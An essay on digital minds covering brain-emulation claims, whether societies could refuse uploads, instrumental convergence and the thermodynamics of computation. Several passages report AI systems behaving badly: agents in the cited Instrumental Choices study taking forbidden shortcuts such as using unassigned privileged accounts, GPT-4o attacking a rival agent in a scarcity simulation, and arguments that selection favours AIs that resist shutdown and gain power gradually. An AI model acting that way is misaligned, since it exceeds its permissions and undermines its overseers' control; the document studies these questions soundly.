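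Money alone would not solve the problem of working out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later there is still no faithful emulation of a worm. One reason is that signals often travel differently from what the wiring predicts, as a team found by stimulating neurons in the worm's head and measuring the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections, and standard maps do not show most of this chemistry. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal may never be practical, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first learning how structure determines function in small animals.

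A demonstration in March 2026 shows how easy it is to overrate progress. The company Eon Systems connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Its co-founder called this a complete brain emulation. But according to the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model neurons are highly simplified, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. More than 1,000 of a fly's neurons carry commands to its body, but only a handful of them steer the simulated walking, through separate software that engineers had already trained to imitate flies. The engineers also chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

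Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a fly's body walk using a model of a worm's nervous system. Another neuroscientist, quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suspects that a random network might also work if engineers trained its connection to the body the same way. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". After the September map appeared, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

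Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. AI could speed up the mapping considerably, but a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as Eon's fly model, and the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers only 0.2% of it. A much smaller test, on a worm, would be more informative. Living worms learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. If a model built from one worm learned to avoid a smell at the same rate as that worm had, and silencing a given neuron affected both in the same way, it would be better evidence for uploading than an emulated mouse that merely walked.

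## Could a society choose to stay biological?

Even if engineers could build digital minds, a society might decide not to build them, or might build them and keep them subordinate. People who think neither choice could last usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Engineers can make digital minds.
2. Digital minds outcompete biological ones.
3. Someone will make them.
4. Nobody can stop everyone.
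5. Therefore control passes to digital minds in every technological society that lasts.

The argument works even if most people oppose the change, because one determined group would be enough to bring it about. But "outcompete" in step 2 could mean that digital minds work for less, that they multiply faster, or that they end up in charge. The conclusion depends on the third meaning, while most of the evidence concerns the first two.

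### Cheap workers and exact copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how copying would affect wages. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who is happy to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy already knows contract law, so it needs only hardware, which it can buy with a loan. Another copy is worth making whenever lawyers earn more than her minimum, so wages fall to the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept, and copies of that upload make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. In his later book *The Age of Em* (quoted by Econlib), Hanson expects wages to fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware", which would be too little to support a person who also has to buy food.

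Wages might rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson argues that machines make human workers more productive while machines do only the few jobs that suit them best, but that wages can fall once machines do most jobs. Rising wages at first would therefore be weak evidence against his forecast.

Copying would also change which values are common. Unlike children, who often reject their parents' values, a copy starts with exactly the values of the original. Hanson expects that uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves will hold a shrinking share of wealth and population, and that ordinary people who stay out of the process will leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a bleaker conclusion in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that unregulated competition could eliminate minds that spend time on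 art, friendship or play, because they have less time and fewer resources for multiplying. It could also eliminate consciousness, if being conscious uses resources without helping minds compete.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI that is not copied from a brain. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

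He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and bars mark averages. The first term is selection, and the second is any change that happens during copying. Suppose half of all AI agents cheat, and companies make three copies of each cheat and two of each honest agent. Selection alone raises the share of cheats from 50% to 60%. If developers find and correct one in six of the cheats' copies, the second term cancels the first and the share stays at 50%. So even when the three conditions hold, selfishness spreads only if selection for it is stronger than the developers' corrections. Hendrycks thinks competition will weaken those corrections.

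The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks offers no formal model of the process. Cowen points out that people will, at least at first, reproduce the AIs that please them, and that few of us want to hire ruthless assistants. We can also write contracts that reward AI agents for good work, as we do with employees. Hendrycks partly anticipates this by noting that users reward systems for *appearing* useful. Cowen says only that people will do the selecting "at least for a while", so his disagreement with Hendrycks is narrower than it seems and concerns what happens after that.

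Hendrycks thinks people will hand over control to AI a little at a time. A company might check its AI's advertisements closely for a year, find nothing wrong and stop checking. Later it gives the AI vaguer instructions, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could be hard to reverse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines fill those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no machine ever seeks power and nobody decides on a handover. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work and governments still court their votes. But voting protects them only while someone with power is willing to count the votes honestly.

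### A thousand minds that double every month

Hanson thinks an economy of uploads could grow extremely fast and "could even double monthly", according to Gizmodo. Suppose that a thousand digital minds double in number every month, and that eight billion biological people double every 15 years. This is generous to the people, since the world's population has never doubled in less than about 37 years. After t months, the biological share of all minds is

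biological share = 1 / (1 + r × 2^(t − t/180))

where r is the starting ratio of digital to biological minds, here one to eight million.

| Months | Digital minds | Biological people | Biological share | Power for the digital minds at 20 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8 billion | Nearly 100% | 20 kilowatts |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 8.4 billion | 99.95% | 82 megawatts |
| 23 | 8.4 billion | 8.7 billion | 51% | 170 gigawatts |
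| 30 | 1.1 trillion | 9.0 billion | 0.8% | 21 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses now |
| 43 | 8.8 quadrillion | 9.4 billion | One in a million | 180 petawatts, about all the sunlight that reaches Earth |

After a year, digital minds are still a tiny minority. Less than a year later they are as numerous as biological people, and seven months after that, biological people make up under 1% of the total. Yet nobody has died or been driven out, and there are more biological people than ever.

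The growth in the last row could not happen on Earth, and it might stop much earlier. If each mind needed 20 kilowatts, about what thirty H100 chips use, a billion of them would use as much energy as humanity does now. They would reach that number in month 20, when biological people were still about 89% of the total. How far the population could grow before it ran short of power would therefore depend heavily on how efficient the minds were.

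Biological humans could become a small minority and still own a large share of the wealth. Hanson expects interest rates to rise with the speed of the digital economy. If returns kept pace with monthly doubling, $1,000 in shares would grow to about a million dollars in ten months. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), concludes that biological humans would have a great life, because robots would dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Hanson is more guarded. He expects people who own nothing but their ability to work to lose out unless someone compensates them, and he recommends taxing uploads for this purpose instead of banning them. He admits that political systems have often failed to find such deals.

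All this depends on the digital majority continuing to respect shares, loans and taxes. As an analogy, Hanson argues that short people don't kill all the tall people because they would have to wonder who would be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. He adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants uploads to live and trade among ordinary people.

The comparison with short and tall people is reassuring only if humans and digital minds also mix. Short and tall people live at the same speed and marry each other. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience an eight-second wait for a human reply as more than two hours, and so might have few human friends. By month 43, digital minds would also outnumber people a million to one and would presumably run the courts and the police. Small, rich minorities in such conditions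 have sometimes kept their property for centuries, but some have lost it suddenly.

If Caplan is right, individuals could stay biological as long as they liked, but their society would still have gone digital in the sense that matters for the transition thesis, because its leading minds would run on computers.

### Technologies that people turned down

Steps 3 and 4 are claims about how societies treat tempting technologies, so we can test them against history. We can also test Dick's Intelligence Principle, that societies will improve intelligence wherever they can. The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

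Geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it much more expensive, and safety rules in the United States have raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until regulators had approved several.

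These cases refute the idea that people always adopt a technology when the gains are large enough. They are weaker evidence that the whole world can refuse one. Italy banned nuclear power, for example, while France built a lot of it. The taboo on geoengineering was close to global, but it weakened quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts also questions how tempted anyone was, since everyone shares the benefits of a cooler planet or cleaner air and no company can charge for most of them. By contrast, a company that owns a useful digital worker can charge for all of its work.

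Leading countries that refuse a technology can still slow everyone else. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved COVID vaccines before the West did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research is in the West.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg surveys a wider range of bans and writes, "None of the bans have been watertight." Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, and governments have fought recreational drugs for decades with little success. Bans on blinding laser weapons and human cloning have worked better. He finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when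 the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

A ban can often work well enough even if someone breaks it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in defiance of nearly everyone in his field. He went to prison, the practice did not spread, and his experiment made little difference to the human species. Digital minds could be different because they can copy themselves or their owners can copy them. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

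Embryo selection tests Dick's principle more directly, because it is a way to raise intelligence that people can already buy. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have a company score each embryo's genetic prospects, then choose the highest-scoring one for implantation. By 2025 at least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, included predicted intelligence in their reports. Few parents have used these services. IVF accounts for only about one American birth in 40, and British rules do not let clinics choose embryos for predicted intelligence.

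On a strict reading this contradicts Dick's principle, since people could improve intelligence and mostly don't, but the improvement is small. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, although companies now advertise larger gains. Parents who decline an expensive procedure for a few uncertain points might still accept one that added fifty. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* as a plausible case of people resisting a tempting technology, but has not investigated it. The better evidence against the principle is that governments restrict these techniques on ethical grounds before anyone knows how large the gains could become. Dick allows that forecasters may underestimate such objections, since the abortion controversy would be minor compared with one about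 replacing the species.

### One authority, and how long it could hold

Most of these refusals depended on many separate decisions. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-maker that can settle conflicts among its members. A democratic world government with enough power would qualify. A singleton would make step 4 false for as long as it lasted. Bostrom, who introduced the term, argued that only a singleton could keep competition from eliminating what people value.

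A singleton could ban digital minds by licensing chip factories and inspecting data centres, or it could allow them and control how fast they multiply. If it held the thousand digital minds in the table to a 15-year doubling time, they would remain one in eight million indefinitely. The danger Dick sees in such restraint comes from competitors, and a singleton has none on its own planet. But a world government might also favour digital minds, and it could then move everyone onto computers more thoroughly than competition would.

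Hanson thought a ban would only delay uploading unless there were a world government, and that even then people might upload and copy themselves in secret. Bans lasting a few decades have precedents. AI Impacts traces resistance to nuclear power back to 1964 and resistance to challenge trials back to 1974. Longer examples are hard to find. Sandberg considers two often-cited ones highly debatable: China's restrictions on sea trade, from 1371 to 1727, and a supposed three-century Ottoman ban on printing. The Chinese rules changed repeatedly, and there is little evidence that the Ottomans ever had a comprehensive ban.

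Even a small annual risk of failure adds up. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. A ban would need an annual risk of about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

The risk could rise as the technology became cheaper. The most capable AI now needs data centres that are easy to see, which is Sandberg's first condition for a workable ban. But if AI keeps getting cheaper as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a project that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. A ban that included chip research would slow the fall in cost. AI Impacts found something similar with nuclear power, where building fewer plants meant that engineers learned less about building them cheaply. Hanson warns that delay would make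 the eventual transition more sudden, because computers would probably keep improving in the meantime.

The risk could also fall. Regulators get blamed for disasters and receive little credit for benefits, so an established authority has a lasting reason to keep refusing permission. It could also stop some breaches in time. In the table, the digital minds need only about 82 megawatts after a year, the output of a small power station, and an authority that found them then could still shut them down. Stopping a breach would be much harder in space. A government on Earth would learn of a breach ten light years away ten years after it happened, and its response would take at least another ten years to arrive.

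On Dick's timescale, even a 500-year ban on digital minds would be a short delay, because it would fit within the roughly thousand years he already allows for the biological phase. For the galaxy to contain many biological civilisations, some societies would have to refuse digital minds for millions of years or lose interest in them altogether. Losing interest is easier to imagine, because a society that doesn't want digital minds has little to police. Sandberg thinks human cloning has stayed rare for this reason.

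### Forecasts that change what people do

*Making AI Inevitable* separates the strong claim that technology will inevitably transform humanity from the weaker claim that it probably will. Forecasters who made the strong claim have a mixed record. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones keep overall growth exponential and that human and machine intelligence will merge as a result in the mid-2040s.

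Sceptics have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth under competition always levels off, expected in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%. In the United States it has passed 92%. *Making AI Inevitable* (January 2025) gives considerable weight to the worry that AI trained on human work might only replicate it, a worry that the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have largely answered. Those discoveries bear on steps 1 and 2 of the argument. The pace of AI improvement is much weaker evidence about step 4, which concerns what governments can enforce.

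Belief in inevitability can also help to bring the outcome about. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the advantage would be so great. A company that would prefer nobody to build such a machine may still build one if it is sure that a rival will. If every company reasons this way, the machine gets built even though they would all have preferred that it wasn't. *Making AI Inevitable* concludes that if human-level AI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. That may underrate money, since companies would be tempted to build better AI for profit even if none of them thought it inevitable. Even so, step 3 is not independent evidence, because part of the reason someone will make digital minds is that people already accept step 4.

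The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that some critics call the narrative of inevitability a mechanism of "technofascism" because it discourages resistance. Companies benefit when people think opposition is hopeless, but that does not make the claim of inevitability false.

Campaigners have tried to show that stopping is possible. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading developer agreed. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed it. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Neither document provided for inspections or penalties, so their failure is weak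 evidence of how a treaty with both would fare.

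## Would digital minds want unlimited information processing?

The best argument for the demand thesis treats processing as an instrumental goal, something that helps with almost any further aim. Most of it appears in Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, the paper that Dvorsky was reporting on. A civilisation that values happiness, they argue, can use resources to create as many happy minds as possible. One that values knowledge can spend them on research and storage. Even a civilisation that values actions for their own sake needs resources to act, and any action with a noticeable effect changes some information. They conclude that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that processing and storage are good measures of how much value a civilisation could create. With the last two steps that the demand thesis needs, the argument runs:

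1. Digital minds have goals.
2. More resources help with nearly any goal.
3. For a digital mind, thinking, remembering and experiencing are all computation, so it can turn resources into what it values by processing information.
4. Therefore more processing would be useful to nearly any digital mind.
5. Therefore digital minds will seek more processing.
6. They will go on seeking it without limit.

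Unlike Harari's creed, this argument would apply to minds of any origin.

Step 3 works best for minds whose concerns all lie inside the computer. An upload who worries about her grandchildren can think about them faster with more processors, but beyond some point the grandchildren need food and company more than they need her thoughts. Cooking a meal changes information, as every action does, but extra processors can't cook it. Sandberg and colleagues concede that their scenario would fail if a civilisation could turn energy into value without computing.

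Even those minds can't always use more processors. By the same paper's estimate, a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster. A mind following one line of thought would therefore gain little from a processor at the far end, but a civilisation that wanted many separate happy lives could run them anywhere.

### How much is enough?

The choice of goal can build in step 6 without anyone noticing. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It breaks into computers to get more computing power and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. But "as many as possible" has no upper limit. A robot that wanted to win one tournament would have much less reason to take computing power and money from others, and so would a civilisation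 that wanted its existing members to be happy.

A simple model shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose that processing comes in units of one data centre drawing a gigawatt, and that a mind buys another unit whenever it is worth more than it costs. Four kinds of mind value the first unit equally but differ over later ones:

- An *insatiable* mind values every unit as much as the first.
- A *slowing* mind values each unit less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. After x units, the next is worth 1/(1 + x) of the first.
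- A *levelling* mind approaches a ceiling. After x units, the next is worth e⁻ˣ of the first.
- A *contented* mind needs five units and has no use for a sixth.

If each unit uses resources worth a fraction c of the first unit's value, the slowing mind stops at 1/c − 1 units and the levelling mind stops at ln(1/c) units.

| Cost of a unit, relative to the worth of the first | Insatiable | Slowing | Levelling | Contented |
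|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | No limit | 9 | 2.3 | 5 |
| One thousandth | No limit | 999 | 6.9 | 5 |
| One millionth | No limit | About a million | 13.8 | 5 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit | No limit | 5 |

Diminishing returns limit demand only if returns fall quickly. The levelling mind is nearly satisfied with seven data centres. Even if the cost of each one fell to 10⁻³⁰ of the first one's value, it would stop at 69, so it would have no reason to take apart a star. At a cost of one millionth of the first one's value, the slowing mind would want a million data centres, which would use about fifty times as much power as humanity does now.

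Nobody knows how quickly the gains from extra computing power diminish for AI. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability. In the linear case, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. A mind that valued only its own ability would then benefit less from each additional unit of processing, but it would still want far more whenever the price fell.

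In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that "stay at home" civilisations might be common, because a civilisation with bounded goals could eventually satisfy them with local resources. By "bounded" they mean that the value the civilisation can get has a ceiling. The levelling mind has such a ceiling but never quite reaches it, so strictly speaking it stops only because processing uses resources, though in practice it stops early.

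Bostrom has argued that even a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips could lead to endless acquisition, since the agent could always use more resources to check that it had counted correctly. This is true if the agent gives up nothing it values by checking. Suppose instead that it starts with a 10% doubt, that each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and that each check uses resources the agent values at a millionth of success. Then five checks are worth making, but a sixth isn't. Doubt makes a contented mind something like a levelling one, which is still far from insatiable.

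### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Step 5 moves from what would be useful to what minds will do, as does Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. That thesis holds that some intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, would help agents with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligent machine that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

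Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He gives an agent random desires by assigning each possible course of events a value independent of the others, then asks what the agent would rationally choose. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it is no more likely to buy more computers than not to, because it is as likely to dislike the result as to like it.

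This is less damaging than it sounds, since resources are useful mainly for later decisions, and no decisions follow a single choice. When Gallow considers sequences of decisions, he finds that agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent can take one prize now or wait and choose among nine others. If its preferences among the ten are random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is among the nine, so it will probably wait. A mind with more processors usually has more programs it could run later, which gives the demand thesis some support.

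But Gallow's bias is towards the *possibility* of further choices. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because many more plans begin with playing. Few actual minds would, which suggests that random desires are a poor guide to what actual minds want. Uploads would start with human desires, and trained AI systems with whatever desires their training produced.

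Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among different outcomes make it better off keeping its options open than being switched off. Thorstad adds Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave, where it can move among a huge number of harmless states such as counting different sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should go there. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, we concede that the number of options is not a good guide to its behaviour. A digital mind could build a Dreamland for itself, so counting options might equally predict that it would withdraw into a private simulation.

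In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this often doesn't help us predict behaviour, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For a mind that wanted to study distant galaxies, a better telescope might give more power than extra processors. Tarsney thinks predicting that agents will seek power is more useful when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The demand thesis is therefore more plausible for a civilisation that could take over a galaxy unopposed than for one digital mind among billions.

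Forecasts that span billions of years also depend on the goals lasting. Gallow finds some tendency for agents to preserve their desires. In his simplest example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose freely between two outcomes, or change them and be certain to choose a particular one. On his assumptions, it has a two-in-three chance of preferring to keep them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If so, a mind could rationally stop wanting more processing, even after wanting it for a million years.

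### Some more, as much as possible, or at any cost

People who agree that digital minds would want more processing may mean different things by it. A mind that composes music might want some more processors if the price is reasonable. It might want as many as possible and spend everything it has on them. Or it might want them whatever the consequences, and take them from others. The demand thesis requires something close to the second attitude. Forecasts in which machines dismantle inhabited planets require the third, unless the machines fail to notice the inhabitants.

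Thorstad distinguishes wanting something from being willing to do anything to get it. He wants to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Omohundro's chess robot commits crimes only because nothing in its goal counts against them, so he recommends giving machines cooperative goals.

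Thorstad thinks modern AI systems are already less single-minded than the robot. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and experiments on AI agents have had more mixed results.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks. In one, an agent had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to submit a job to a cluster of AI chips before a deadline, and could use its own quota or a more privileged account not assigned to it. Most versions of the tasks forbade the shortcut. Overall, the agents took shortcuts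 in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of those 86 runs. They took shortcuts in 17% of their runs, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

So some agents will break rules to get what they need for a task, including computing resources. This is evidence for a limited version of step 5, but it hardly bears on step 6, because the tasks did not test whether agents would keep collecting resources after they had enough. A more direct test would be to offer an agent free computing power after it finished its work, and see whether it took any and when it stopped.

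*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt. The published averages suggest only six trials per condition, so 83.3% probably means five out of six. Even so, the models differed more than we would expect if scarcity alone were enough to make all capable agents grab resources.

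### Modest minds with dangerous neighbours

Competition could make even contented minds want as much processing as they can get. Suppose that two minds are in conflict over something worth V, perhaps their own survival. If one has x units of processing and the other has y, the first keeps it with probability

x / (x + y)

Suppose two minds compete for something worth V, and each unit of processing costs c. If both act in their own interest, each buys V/(4c) units. Together they spend half of V, and each still has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if each had bought one unit. When the price falls tenfold, both buy ten times as much and neither is any safer. A mind that needs only five units for its own purposes could therefore end up with millions, unless it and its rival could agree to stop and each could check that the other had. The same pressure can operate among the populations of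 copies that Hanson describes, or between civilisations.

Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any advanced civilisation would want to preserve itself and acquire resources, but would not need ever more energy or matter. Efficient technology, recycling and a stable population would keep its physical needs low, and materials from other stars would cost more to transport than to produce at home. It would instead want information from elsewhere, especially about threats. It could never be sure it was safe, because nobody can predict future discoveries and a stronger rival might arrive from another galaxy. Lane expects it to hide, and to destroy any civilisation that might become dangerous.

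Lane's civilisation would do terrible things to stay safe while using fairly modest resources. In the two-mind model, extra processing always improves a mind's chances, but if rivals can see and attack a large installation, growing may be more dangerous than staying small. Fear is a reason to want unlimited processing only if the extra defences protect a mind more than the extra attention endangers it.

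### Brin's objection

Brin warned that minds absorbed in computing could overlook a danger in the physical world. He was writing about dormant civilisations, but the warning also applies to those that are awake and busy with their own simulations. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that before a civilisation goes dormant, it could set up automatic systems to watch over its territory, stop invaders, and prevent its own members from starting early. Spare copies would protect these systems against accidents, and a system that slowly keeps adding backups has, in principle, some chance of lasting forever. Defenders would have an advantage because moving weapons between stars takes a lot of resources, although an attacker could gather forces from a growing region as news of the war spread.

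The guardians would still have to deal with threats their designers never imagined. If Lane is right that discoveries are unpredictable, fixed instructions won't remain adequate over billions of years, and the guardians will have to learn and invent. They would then need a good deal of processing themselves, and their makers would have to trust them not to develop other plans.

Brin's objection is therefore a good one against minds that ignore the outside world, but a mind can want a great deal of processing without ignoring the world. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* reports an argument by Daniel Dewey that even an AI interested only in rewarding itself might keep acquiring energy and space so that nobody could interrupt it. If careless minds tend to be destroyed, those that survive will want some of their processing for defence. How much they want would depend on how dangerous they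 think their surroundings are, and a contented civilisation with good evidence that it was alone could maintain a small defence and seek no more processing.

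## How much information processing does physics allow?

A civilisation that wanted to process as much information as possible would have to use its energy as efficiently as possible. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and this minimum is lower at lower temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that old civilisations may be waiting for the universe to cool.

### The Landauer limit

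The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out this minimum in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, which turns two possible states into one. But the laws of physics don't allow two different states of an isolated system to become the same state, so the difference must pass into the surroundings, usually as heat.

Physicists use entropy to measure how many states a system could be in. Erasing a bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat E flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by E/T. The least heat that will do is therefore

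E = kT ln 2

| Surroundings | Temperature | Least energy per erased bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep space today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.8 × 10²² |
| The coldest that space will get | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

Today's computers are far from the limit. In 2023 a fast logic gate used about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). That is about 230,000 times the limit at room temperature. The supercomputer El Capitan uses about 90 million times the limit per bit of output, because it also moves data and runs other equipment. The energy per logic operation has fallen about 500-billion-fold since 1950, so a civilisation at our stage could gain a great deal from better engineering before it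 had any reason to consider the temperature of space.

A civilisation could also build in colder places, but colder computers need more surface area to shed their heat. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of structures that captures all of a star's light. Gurses cites an estimate that one running at the Landauer limit could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations a second. A colder sphere could do more with the same light, but the heat radiated by each square metre is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a sphere at a tenth of the temperature would need 10,000 times the surface area.

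A sphere around the Sun would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun at 300 K, and about 170 times that distance at 30 K. Wright (2023) estimates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. At the same thickness, the 30 K sphere would take about 30,000 Earths, more than 60 times the mass of all the Sun's planets. Wright concludes that a small, hot sphere is generally the best use of a limited mass, and that nesting shells to reuse their waste heat brings little or no advantage.

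### Waiting for a colder universe

Empty space is at 2.7 K because it contains faint radiation left over from the early universe, the cosmic microwave background. The expansion of space stretches and cools this radiation. Because the expansion is accelerating, the temperature will eventually halve about every ten billion years. It will not reach zero, though. In an accelerating universe, a horizon surrounds every observer, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off very faint radiation at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

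The present temperature is about 10³⁰ times higher than this floor. Since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, a joule will eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy after the universe has cooled, would therefore allow about a hundred times as many erasures as the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues put the cooling time at 1.4 trillion years, but a fall by a factor of 10³⁰ is about a hundred halvings, which would take about 1 trillion years at the expansion rate they use.

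The temperature floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. If the temperature fell for ever, waiting a little longer would always allow more computation from the same energy, and the civilisation would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues don't think the wait would be a hardship, because minds that run as software could pause and experience a trillion years as an instant.

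To explain why we see nobody, they also make six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that no faction starts early.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

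Together, these explain how the sky could look empty if a civilisation had a reason to wait. None of them is about thermodynamics. The most serious criticism is of the separate claim that a civilisation would have a reason to wait.

### From 10³⁰ to something more realistic

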